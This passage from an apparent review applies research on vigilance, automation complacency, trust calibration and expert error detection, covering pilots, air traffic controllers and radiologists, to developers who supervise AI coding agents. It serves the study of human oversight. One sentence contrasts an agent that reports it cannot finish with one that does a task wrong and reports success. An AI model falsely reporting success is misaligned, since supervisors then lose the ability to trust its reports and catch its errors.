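Time on watch also affected some kinds of error much more than others. In the first hour, students without the aid took an average of 19.8 seconds to notice two aircraft at the same altitude, and in the second hour they took 30.4 seconds. Both groups noticed when an aircraft's altitude reading changed to three Xs about as quickly at the end as at the start, and nobody missed one. A student could see the Xs directly but had to compare several readings to find two aircraft at the same altitude. An earlier study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, *The Effect of Increased Monitoring Load on Vigilance Performance*, found that detection slowed over time only at the highest of three traffic levels,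 with 16 aircraft on the screen. Many of an agent's errors resemble the altitude conflicts, because a command looks wrong only when someone compares it with the task or an earlier step.

### Adding other work

The students in the 1989 experiment had only the radar screen to deal with. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave participants more to do in a flight simulation on a personal computer. Participants had to keep a target on course by hand, manage the fuel, and catch any malfunctions in the aircraft's systems that an automated monitoring routine missed. Across two experiments, 40 people took part in four half-hour sessions.

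For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, its reliability alternated between high and low every ten minutes. People doing all three tasks caught 33% of the routine's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was their only task, people caught nearly all the failures whether or not reliability varied.

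The combination of constant reliability and competing work therefore seems to make people miss failures. Reliability did not have to be high, since people also missed many failures of a consistently mediocre routine. Perhaps changes in reliability prompted people to keep checking, while a steady routine gave them no reason to look again. The single-task result also offers a better explanation for Thackray and Touchstone's finding than motivation alone, because their students had no other work to distract them from the radar.

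People are complacent, in the strict sense, when they check less often than the error rate warrants. Missed failures alone don't prove this, because someone with three tasks has to neglect each of them some of the time and could miss many failures even while dividing their attention sensibly. But the workload is a less convincing explanation here, because the varying-reliability group had the same three tasks and caught more than twice as many failures.

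People still missed failures when Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the monitored display from the edge of the screen to the centre in 1997. The display's original position, where people busy with other tasks rarely looked, therefore can't fully explain the earlier misses. Evidently, having the information in view is not enough if the person is attending to something else, so putting an agent's log in the middle of the developer's screen may not fix the problem.

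The automation in these experiments failed more often than a good industrial system does, so Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) gave 36 students sessions in which it failed only once. Fewer students caught the failure when they had other tasks as well, and fewer caught it when it came late in a session than when it came early. Sessions with a single failure are closer to the situation of the developer with three hundred prompts. But each session records only one detection or miss, so the detection rates are much less certain than in an experiment with many failures.

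### Supervising several drones

A later simulation was closer to the job of supervising a group of agents. For two hours, 131 students each managed four drones and carried out several tasks, including answering messages and checking warning lights. Software suggested answers to two kinds of image task, and the students had to confirm or change each answer before time ran out. In one task, they counted diamonds among other shapes. In the other, they checked whether the software had correctly picked out enemy tanks, which looked much like friendly ones. The software was right 87% of the time for one group of students and 60% for the other.

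The students who had the less reliable software stayed fairly accurate on the tank task for 45 minutes. Their accuracy then fell over the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes, perhaps because they could see the drones nearing the end of their routes and made a final effort. Accuracy fell less with the more reliable software, and in both groups it fell less for counting diamonds than for the tank task. It started to fall later than in most vigilance experiments, possibly because the students kept switching between tasks.

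The students agreed with the software's suggestions on the tank task less often as time passed, even when it was right 87% of the time. The researchers had expected the opposite, that tired students would accept more. Tired people can therefore do worse by rejecting correct suggestions or leaving items unanswered, not only by accepting suggestions uncritically. In this experiment, the students ignored more items after the first 45 minutes.

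The students rated the workload at about 36 out of 100 and became much less engaged without becoming more distressed, which looks more like boredom than the strain Grier and colleagues observed. The study's researchers suggested that both explanations could apply, since even this light work could slowly use up mental resources while the students also lost motivation. But the students' software was wrong at least one time in eight, which gave them much more practice at disagreeing than a developer gets with an agent that is nearly always right.

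### How far these results apply to real work

Laboratory tasks are unlike most jobs. Grier and colleagues took away the students' watches and phones and left each student in a soundproof chamber with a screen of dots. People who monitor systems for a living can often take a break, talk to a colleague or switch tasks, which may restore their attention. They also know why their work matters. Some critics argue that the experimental displays cause the decline by boring people and giving them no control over what happens.

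Some evidence supports this objection. Warm describes experiments by Adams and colleagues in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline in detection, although they missed many signals from the start. If real work is similarly varied, the usual decline over time may be a poor guide to it, and a supervisor's average level of attention would matter more than how long they have been watching.

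Defenders of the research can point out that it began with a failure in the field, where lives depended on the radar operators. In a more recent test that Warm also reports, soldiers became slower to spot enemy silhouettes during three hours of simulated sentry duty. Laboratory tasks can also be easier than real ones. According to Grier and colleagues, between 2% and 5% of the events in a typical experiment are signals, and real signals can be rarer. The last section's calculations suggest that people would miss a larger share of rarer signals. Warm and others add that automation is making real jobs more like the laboratory by turning operators into monitors.

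The complacency experiments also pose a problem for the critics. Switching between tasks may protect people from the vigilance decrement, but in the 1993 experiment, other tasks caused people to miss the automation's failures. A developer who only watches an agent is likely to get bored. Answering email as well may keep the developer alert, but they may then miss what the agent does. As a remedy, researchers have tried periodically handing the automated task back to the operator.

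### The attentional account

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey built this competition for attention into a single model of complacency and automation bias. The outcome depends on the person, the situation and the automation together. A person who tends to trust machines will give an automated task less attention, especially when the automation has been reliable and other work is pressing. Usually nothing goes wrong, so they come to believe it is safe to pay the task even less attention.

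This account explains why people caught nearly all the failures in 1993 when they had no other task, and why moving the display to the centre did not help. It also fits the findings on varying reliability, since visible failures would keep people from learning that checking is unnecessary. It is less helpful for predicting how often a particular supervisor will miss an error, because that can depend on many features of the person, the job and the system.

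On this account, people learn from success to pay less attention, so a supervisor with long experience of a reliable agent could become worse at catching its errors. The experiments in this section could hardly test that, because most of the participants were students with no professional experience of the task, and many had practised it for an hour or less.

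## Experiments on how people set their trust in automation

Paying less attention to a reliable agent is a mistake only if the supervisor trusts it more than its reliability warrants. How well trust matches reliability is called trust calibration.

### Why an average misleads

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, distinguish calibration from resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when reliability changes. A developer has poor resolution if they trust an agent that is right 80% of the time almost as much as one that is right 99% of the time. Specificity is whether a person trusts the right function at the right moment. A developer whose trust is specific might let an agent edit files freely but read every change it makes to a database. They would also reconsider that trust when the supplier replaces the model behind the agent.

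Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks and gets 990 (99%) right. Twenty of the tasks are changes to the structure of a database, and it gets only 14 (70%) of those right. A supervisor who expects 99% accuracy on every kind of task will greatly overestimate the agent's accuracy on database changes, which account for six of its ten errors. A supervisor who can recognise the errors would find one on average by checking 100 tasks at random, but all six database errors by checking only the 20 database changes.

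Subject knowledge helps with recognising a bad database change. Knowing to look there takes experience with the particular agent.

### Trust in a simulated milk plant

Much of what psychologists know about how trust in automation changes comes from experiments in which people run a simulated factory. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, simulated a milk pasteurisation plant. Operators had to heat as much milk as possible to the right temperature. They controlled the heating themselves, but could either set the feed pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller.

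Jieun Lee rebuilt the plant for a replication and describes the method in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). After each run, operators marked a 100-millimetre line to show how much they trusted the pump and other lines to rate qualities such as its predictability. The researchers made the pump or its display inaccurate by either a constant or a varying amount.

Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence in the automation lowered the operators' trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent equipment. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and did the work by hand when they distrusted it. They also monitored it less the more they trusted it.

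A fault's predictability mattered as much as its size. According to Lee and See, a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant error, which operators could learn to correct for. Coding agents' errors rarely repeat exactly, so even small ones are likely to reduce trust. The finding about components may not apply well to coding agents. An agent edits files, runs tests and changes databases through one interface, so its supervisor may form a single level of trust for all of it.

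John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a dissertation supervised by Moray, followed trust over time in the same kind of plant. Faults affected trust over several trials, not just the one in which they occurred. Lee and See describe the pattern as exponential, with the largest effect at once and a shrinking remainder afterwards:

remaining effect after n trials = initial effect × kⁿ

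k is a number between 0 and 1, and a higher k means trust adjusts more slowly. If k were 0.8, about a third of the effect would remain after five trials and about a tenth after ten.

The formula implies that trust eventually returns to its old level once the fault is gone, but in Lee and Moray's experiments it did not recover fully. Lee and See suggest that this was partly because operators who had switched to manual control no longer saw the automatic controller working, so they could not learn that it had improved. Later studies found better recovery. Jieun Lee concluded from milk-plant and driving experiments that error-free experience can restore trust. In *The more you know* (Kraus and colleagues, 2019), a study of automated driving, trust dipped only briefly after the car signalled the driver to take over, then kept rising. Perhaps the drivers recovered more easily because they kept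 seeing the automation work. A developer who stops using an agent after a bad week is more like the operators who switched to manual control, because the developer no longer sees whether the agent has improved.

Operators' use of the automation depended on their confidence in their own skill as well as their trust in the automation. They tended to choose manual control when their self-confidence was high and their trust in the controller was low. In John Lee's second experiment, a model combining trust, self-confidence and each operator's general bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used three automatic controllers. Those figures include the effect of individual bias, so they overstate how much trust and self-confidence explain by themselves.

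People can also misjudge their own ability. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people trusted themselves more than an automated system that reproduced their own performance exactly. In another, a navigation aid's errors reduced drivers' trust more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. Expertise could therefore make supervisors more willing to overrule an agent, which could protect them from its errors but also lead them to reject correct work.

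These experiments mostly describe what happens when people notice a fault. A defect the supervisor misses gives them no reason to lower their trust, so their confidence can stay high.

### What people do after seeing an error

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) examined how people respond when they do see an automated aid's mistakes. In three studies, students looked at slides of terrain around Fort Sill, a US Army base, and decided whether each showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also indicated whether a soldier was present.

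The students initially assumed the aid was trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance, even when they were unwarranted.

The explanations in these studies seem to have worked partly by reassuring people, whereas a good explanation should improve specificity by telling them which cases to check. Many coding agents can fluently explain what went wrong after a failure, which could restore a developer's trust without making the next failure less likely. However, the students had less at stake than a developer with a live database, and a developer can sometimes test whether the explanation is true.

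### The first failure after a long success

A supervisor who has never seen an agent fail has had nothing to correct their initial trust. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) created this situation in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process-control system. Some had an aid that gave perfect advice for several trials and then failed without warning, giving one group a wrong diagnosis and another group no diagnosis. A control group worked without an aid.

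While the aid was right, it made people faster and more accurate and reduced their workload. When it failed, wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. When the advice stopped, people took longer and became somewhat less accurate, which the researchers attributed to complacency. They attributed the larger loss of accuracy from wrong advice to automation bias, and recommended that aids show when their advice is less certain.

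The difference makes sense because people could see when advice was missing and knew they had to make the diagnosis themselves, while wrong advice looked just like the earlier correct advice. Likewise, a coding agent that stops and reports that it cannot finish a task is safer than one that does the task wrong and reports success. Silence is more dangerous when it is the normal state, as with an alarm, because people can't tell whether the system is safe or the alarm has failed.

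The amount of work automation does also affects what happens when it first fails. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes an experiment with a simulated robotic arm. Some people steered the arm by hand, some followed a guidance line on the screen, and some supervised an autopilot that followed the line for them. After six correct runs, the seventh used wrong coordinates that led the arm into a table, and the proximity warning also failed.

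The autopilot produced the best results in the normal runs and the worst when the coordinates were wrong. The guidance line improved on manual control and did little harm when it failed. Most coding agents resemble the autopilot because they carry out steps as well as suggest them. But the experiment recorded only one failure per person, as did Molloy and Parasuraman's single-failure sessions.

### Relying on help with hard tasks

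People's ratings of their trust only weakly predict their behaviour. Researchers can therefore also measure how well trust is calibrated by comparing how often people follow an aid with how often it is right, separately for easy and hard cases.

In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, published in 2025, participants steered a ship past another with the help of an automated adviser. The closer the ships would come if nobody acted, the harder it was to tell which way to turn. The experiment made the adviser err more often on the harder trials because real automation plausibly does so too.

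If that is right, people may rely on automation most where it is weakest. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), participants classified shapes with reliable help, unreliable help or none. On difficult tasks, they were more likely to seek help and it influenced them more. Unreliable help could make their performance worse. Help improved efficiency most on difficult tasks when participants worked with one kind at a time, but this gain was less apparent when the researchers mixed the three conditions at random. People may find it hard to adjust their reliance from moment to moment, although the switching could have slowed them for other reasons.

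Relying more on an aid in hard cases can be good calibration, because people also make more mistakes in those cases. The agent in the earlier example gets 70% of database changes right. A supervisor who would get only 60% right, and who cannot tell which of the agent's changes are wrong, does better by accepting its work. Accepting it would be a mistake for a database administrator who would get 95% right, but the administrator's knowledge helps only if they know that the agent's 99% record does not extend to databases.

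### When checking less is sensible

Neville Moray and the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that people who miss a failure aren't necessarily complacent, because even the best pattern of checking will miss some failures. Lee and See explain that Moray called such a pattern eutactic, meaning that it strikes the right balance between the effort of monitoring and the probability of failure.

The argument comes down to a simple comparison. A check is worthwhile when

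chance of an error × chance that the check catches it × cost of the error > cost of the check

Suppose a check takes five minutes and always catches an error. If the agent is wrong 1% of the time, checking saves time on average only when an error would take more than 500 minutes, or a little over eight hours, to repair. If the agent is wrong 30% of the time, checking saves time whenever the repair would take more than about 17 minutes. Suppose a developer believes the error rate for database work is 1% when it is actually 30%. Given that belief, it is sensible to skip checking a database change that would take two hours to repair, even though the check would be worthwhile at the actual rate. This developer needs to know the error rate for database work, and telling them to be more attentive would not help much.

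To show that someone was complacent, a researcher has to establish how much checking the situation warranted. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* notes that researchers have often simply counted any missed or slow detection as complacency.

Some evidence supports Moray and Inagaki. TU Delft's lecture slides *Cyber Ergonomics Sampling Behavior* summarise research in which the signals' behaviour affected how people monitored them more than the display method did. Experienced people were more sensitive to the signals' statistics. In John Lee's fourth experiment, operators looked more often at controllers they distrusted. Both results suggest that people direct their checks towards likely trouble.

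Other evidence is harder to reconcile with sensible checking. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites findings that people may keep depending on a diagnostic aid after its reliability falls below about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a study in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people doing the task manually. Wickens's model of where people look combines the likelihood and importance of an event with how conspicuous a display is, then subtracts the effort of moving the eyes to it. People may therefore look too rarely at an important but inconspicuous display in a distant corner.

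A more decisive experiment would record every check and change one factor at a time. If the error rate stays the same but each error does ten times as much damage, a sensible supervisor should check more. One who doesn't, despite knowing about the greater damage and having time to check, is probably over-trusting the system or acting out of habit. If a supervisor looks directly at the faulty command and still approves it, the failure cannot be explained by their checking something else at the time.

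Questionnaires are a poor substitute for such measurements. Lee and See report that when an automated system's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%.

A supervisor who rarely checks also has little evidence for estimating the error rate. In the example of 1,000 tasks, someone who checks 100 at random will see about two of the 20 database changes. If they see exactly two, there is a nearly even chance that both are correct.

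## Experiments with pilots, controllers, radiologists and other professionals

Most participants in the experiments so far were students. Pilots, air traffic controllers and radiologists have years of practice and know how much harm a missed error can do, so they might do much better. To find out, researchers have planted errors in flight simulators, radar displays and sets of medical scans. Few of these studies gave novices the same task, so they are better evidence of how often experts miss errors than of how much expertise helps.

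### Pilots and false warnings

*Automation Bias*, a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested pilots of "glass" cockpits, where computer screens replace most of the dials. In simulated flights, the automation sometimes failed to flag a problem or gave a false indication, including a false message about an engine fire. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire, but virtually all the pilots shut down the engine anyway.

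Shutting down the engine could have been a sensible precaution even on weak evidence, because an airliner can fly without one of its engines, while an uncontrolled fire could destroy it. When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, however, they tended to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. This suggests that they had not knowingly acted on one doubtful message, since they would not have needed a second cue to do that. But memory can also fill in details after the event, so the false recollections don't prove that the pilots believed in those cues at the time.

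Mosier and colleagues also made some pilots accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

Researchers need a group that works without an aid to find out how many errors the aid causes. Skitka made this comparison with 80 students in *Automation*, a report for NASA. The students kept a marker on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. Half had an aid that announced when something needed a response, but it missed six of 100 events. Students with the aid responded to 65% of those six events, compared with 97% for students without it. The aid still raised accuracy over all 100 events from about 84% to 89%,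 so an organisation that measured only average accuracy would have judged it a success.

The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.9 of them. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

In a second experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, in which the second student helped with the monitoring while doing multiplication problems. The pairs made as many errors as the students working alone. Crews of professional pilots also showed automation bias in a parallel study at NASA. That study had no pilots flying alone, so it can't show whether having a colleague reduced the bias.

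Some students also learned about both kinds of error and how to prevent them. They followed an average of 2.6 wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events, perhaps because these gave them no instruction to check.

### Pilots monitoring a routine flight

A later NASA study looked at how well pilots do ordinary monitoring, when no automation fails. In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) observed 16 active Boeing 747 pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a full-motion simulator. While a colleague flew, the pilots had to make a standard spoken callout as the aircraft descended to each assigned altitude. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether they were thinking about the flight or something else.

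The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25%, and only one pilot made all nine of their callouts. The miss rate did not rise during the flights, which averaged 16.5 minutes. In laboratory experiments, most of the usual vigilance decrement appears within that time, but these pilots rarely watched for more than a few minutes without interruption.

Pilots made 82% of the callouts when they were only monitoring, but 42% when they were talking or operating equipment as a callout came due. They did not appear to schedule other work around the callouts, perhaps because air traffic control and the other pilot determined the timing of much of that work. The researchers did not assign these busy moments at random, so some of the difference may reflect harder parts of the flight. The difference is consistent with the 1993 laboratory finding that competing work makes people miss failures.

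The pilots' minds also wandered. They reported thoughts unrelated to the flight in 36% of the checks overall, and in about 43% of the checks made when they had nothing else to do. They often timed these thoughts well. During the approach to the airport, 84% of their off-task thoughts came when they had no altitude to watch for. The arrival phase offered few such breaks, and pilots made 91% of the callouts that came before a report of being on task, but 68% of those that came before a report of mind wandering.

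Experience may even have encouraged the pilots' minds to wander. Their thoughts drifted from the start of each flight, possibly because they already knew how rarely they would have to step in, which laboratory participants have to learn. Casner and Schooler suggest this explanation but had no inexperienced group for comparison.

A pilot's role made a clearer difference. With the automation fully engaged, both pilots were in effect watching it, but participants reported off-task thoughts in 21% of checks when they were responsible for flying and in 41% when they were monitoring. Like the pilots in the 1998 study who felt accountable, they seem to have paid more attention when flying was their job. A developer who hands a task to an agent may similarly feel less involved, even while remaining responsible for the result.

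Missing one callout is rarely dangerous. The other pilot in the simulator had instructions not to volunteer help, so a normal crew might have caught some of the misses. The study is good evidence that highly experienced people miss routine signals, but it does not measure how often a real crew would miss an emergency.

### Controllers who watch instead of directing traffic

Air traffic controllers are an especially useful comparison because their work is already largely monitoring. In the 1990s, aviation planners proposed letting pilots choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft while controllers watched. Metzger and Parasuraman tested the effect of this change in 2001. In their experiment, as summarised in the research notes *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, 14 certified controllers handled similar simulated traffic under two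 conditions. In one, they detected conflicts between aircraft and gave instructions to resolve them, while in the other they only clicked a button to report a conflict.

Air traffic controllers detected conflicts an average of 251 seconds ahead when they were in charge and 197 seconds ahead when they were only monitoring. Monitoring delayed detection by almost two minutes in heavy traffic, with about 17 aircraft on the screen, but did not delay it with about 11.

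Whether controllers were monitoring or in charge did not significantly change the share of conflicts they missed altogether, but the amount of traffic did. They missed about 15% in moderate traffic and 65% in heavy traffic. Being in charge therefore gave controllers more warning but did not prevent overload. The controllers were not used to aircraft choosing their own routes, so practice might reduce both the delays and the misses. They were also watching pilots make decisions, and watching a computer could affect their attention differently.

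Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers a computer aid that detected conflicts. When the aid was reliable, controllers performed better and had a lower workload. When it was inaccurate, they were worse at detecting one particular conflict than they were without any aid. The students with a monitoring aid showed the same pattern. Because the controllers' result comes from a single conflict, it shows that professionals are vulnerable but doesn't provide a reliable failure rate.

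### Radiologists and recruiters given bad advice

Radiologists usually have more time than controllers, and the image stays in front of them while they decide. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested whether these conditions let radiologists catch wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, calls the study the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias in this kind of work.

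In the experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and graded each on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed that a new AI product was suggesting a grade, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The researchers made the first ten correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Readers' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
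|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were correct, but experience made a difference when they were wrong. Of the 12 cases with wrong suggestions, very experienced readers graded about five and a half correctly on average, and inexperienced readers between two and three. The very experienced readers' success rate was more than double that of the inexperienced readers, but they still graded most of these cases incorrectly.

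The study had no condition without advice. Correct suggestions probably helped readers reach 80%, so the table overstates how far wrong advice pulls them below their unaided performance. The researchers also made nearly a third of the later suggestions wrong, which may be much more than a hospital would tolerate from a real product. Readers might check even less if there were fewer errors.

Experts outside medicine have also followed biased advice. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in which about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some received recommendations from a system that discriminated against certain applicants, while others had a fair one. Participants were about as likely to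 follow the discriminatory system as the fair one.

This error is harder to see than a wrong mammogram grade. Rejecting one qualified woman may look like a reasonable judgement call, and the discrimination becomes visible only when someone compares many decisions. Without that comparison, even a recruiter who knows what makes a good candidate can miss it. Supervisors of coding agents have a similar problem when each change looks defensible but the agent keeps making the same questionable choice.

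### Rare and unexpected targets

Professionals also miss things when no machine is advising them. The earlier calculations predicted that even a careful supervisor will let a larger share of dangerous requests through when such requests are rare. Psychologists have measured this kind of rise in missed targets and call it the prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had untrained volunteers search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

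Training did not remove the effect, which Wolfe and colleagues later found in newly trained airport security screeners searching X-ray images of bags. The best evidence on experienced professionals at work is *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013). They slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancer rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer. Readers missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the later session.

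Because the cancers were identical, their difficulty cannot explain the gap. If the radiologists could tell cancers from healthy tissue equally well in both settings, they must have required more evidence in the clinic, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. For a reader with a d′ of 2, a fall in prevalence from 50% to 1% would justify raising the threshold by about 2.3 standard deviations if the harm from each kind of error stayed the same. On that assumption, the radiologists raised their threshold much less than the lower prevalence justified, so they may have resisted its influence quite well. Other differences between a special reading session and a busy clinic, such as the number of interruptions, may also account for some of the misses.

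AI could unintentionally change how often experts see the problems they are looking for. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* notes that hospitals can use AI to sort scans by risk, which gives radiologists a list with more cancers than usual and may shift their criterion for flagging a scan without their noticing. By the same logic, readers of the low-risk list could become less cautious. A supervisor could also become less cautious when an agent stops making common mistakes, because the supervisor would then see danger even less often.

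*The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (Drew, Võ and Wolfe, 2013) reports a test of whether experts notice something they are not looking for. Twenty-four radiologists searched lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. In the last scan, the researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not report seeing it, although an eye tracker showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it.

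The researchers gave the same task to 25 people with no medical training. The radiologists found 55% of the nodules and the untrained group found 12%, so expertise helped a great deal with the expected target. Four radiologists and none of the untrained people noticed the gorilla, but with such small groups this is weak evidence that expertise also helps with unexpected targets.

A radiologist who misses a gorilla, which is harmless and absurd, might well notice a large tumour that was not a nodule. But the eye tracking shows that most of the radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked straight at it. A developer checking an agent's changes for programming errors could likewise look straight at a line that sends data to the wrong place and not notice it.

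### Skills that fade with disuse

All these studies measured professionals at a single point in their careers. Bainbridge predicted that automation would also make them less skilled, because they would practise less. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) provides some evidence on this from the same 16 Boeing 747 pilots who missed a quarter of their altitude callouts. The pilots flew with different amounts of automation and then without the flight management computer, which normally tracks the route.

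The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft held up reasonably well. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with all the automatic flight aids off, yet the group made few serious errors when flying that way. Some had more trouble when they used part of the automation. During a missed approach, when an aircraft breaks off its landing and climbs away, pilots steering by hand with the computer's guidance strayed from their speed on 38% of assignments, compared with 6% without the guidance.

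The pilots did worse at navigation. None said they practised navigating with the older radio equipment alone. They still remembered how to operate it, but they lost track of where they were in the procedure and what came next. Seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the permitted minimum altitude. Only one completed the sequence without a navigation error.

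The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly switching off the system that normally warns of such failures. In the first two failures, the pilots had working instruments elsewhere in the cockpit, but in the third, every airspeed reading was wrong.

| Fault | Pilots who remarked that something was wrong | Pilots who cross-checked other instruments | Pilots who diagnosed the fault | Result |
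|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow altimeter | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% strayed from their altitude |
| Wrong heading | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% strayed from their heading |
| Wrong airspeed | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% triggered a stall warning |

Pilots usually noticed that something was wrong, but many commented on the strange reading and then kept following the faulty instrument. All five who did not check another altimeter strayed from their altitude. At least nine pilots both diagnosed the altimeter fault and strayed, so a correct diagnosis did not guarantee that they held their altitude. Half the pilots triggered the stall warning four or more times before they resolved the airspeed problem.

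Casner and colleagues attribute the weaker skills to disuse, especially among pilots who stop following what the automation does. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. But the researchers had not tested these pilots before they moved to automated aircraft and had no comparison group that had kept practising, so some pilots may always have been more distractible and worse at navigation. Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling readings did no better when the instruments failed. If disuse is the cause, occasional practice with familiar faults may not restore the lost skills.

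*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors' performance before and after four centres in Poland introduced AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the introduction to 22.4% in the three months after.

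Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have become used to waiting for the AI to highlight a growth, and looked less actively when it was off. That habit might be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

Critics also offered an explanation that does not involve dependence on AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled between the two periods, from 795 to 1,382, so tired or hurried doctors could have missed more. The results with AI give this objection some support, because doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was no better than their earlier rate without it. Something else about the workload or the patients may also have changed. The study gives reason for concern but does not prove that doctors lost skill,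 because the researchers did not randomly assign them to work with or without AI.

### Where experience protected people

In at least one experiment, the most experienced professionals completely resisted wrong advice. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who examined 20 scans of the brain's blood vessels, once with AI and once without. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation in a blood vessel as a possible aneurysm, or bulge.

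Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these misleading scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% when they saw its false marks. The rate fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers.

The type of error probably explains some of the contrast with the mammogram study. A false mark points to one place, and an expert who has seen the same harmless variation many times can recognise and dismiss it. A wrong BI-RADS grade applies to the whole image, so the reader has no specific feature to reject. But the result is based on only 30 readings at each level of experience, which is consistent with three readers looking at ten misleading scans each. It also concerns false alarms, and a radiologist who can dismiss a false mark may still overlook an aneurysm that the AI has left unmarked.

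Other medical experiments are less encouraging. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound specialists, describes a chest X-ray study in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect AI advice even after learning that the system was unreliable. In pathology, an AI assistant improved readers' overall performance but led them to accept wrong suggestions on hard cases. In the earlier shape-classification experiment, help also influenced people most on difficult tasks.

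Across these studies, experience helped professionals most when something had already drawn their attention to the right place and they could settle the question from their own knowledge. It helped radiologists find nodules and dismiss false aneurysm findings. It helped much less when pilots had competing work or when radiologists had to notice something they were not looking for.

Recognising the problem may not be enough either. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, doctors training in breast imaging were shown AI risk estimates, some of them misleading, as they graded mammograms and recommended what to do next. When the estimate was misleading but the doctors graded the mammogram correctly, they still changed the patient's recommended care to follow the AI 19.4% of the time.

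## Simulator experiments on taking back control and supervising several machines

Radiologists can usually take their time over a decision, but someone supervising a moving machine has to work out what it is doing and take control while it is still moving. Researchers have used simulators and test tracks to measure how long this takes and how many machines one person can supervise.

### What people lose when a program decides

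In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that uses stored knowledge to recommend or make decisions. They varied how much control people kept, then made the expert system fail. People with less control had lower situation awareness, which is the grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. They also took longer to decide what to do after the failure, although their workload ratings did not differ significantly.

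Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from making decisions to watching a program make them. Bainbridge had worried that people would lose skill as well as awareness, but skills hardly fade during an experiment. The delay therefore suggests that people can lose awareness while they still know how to do the job.

*Autonomous Horizons* (2015), a U.S. Air Force report from Endsley's time as the service's chief scientist, divides the delay into the time people take to detect that something has gone wrong and the time they then take to diagnose it. A coding agent gathers information, carries out tasks, generates options and chooses between them. According to the report, people find it harder to stay aware when automation does the last two than when it does the first two.

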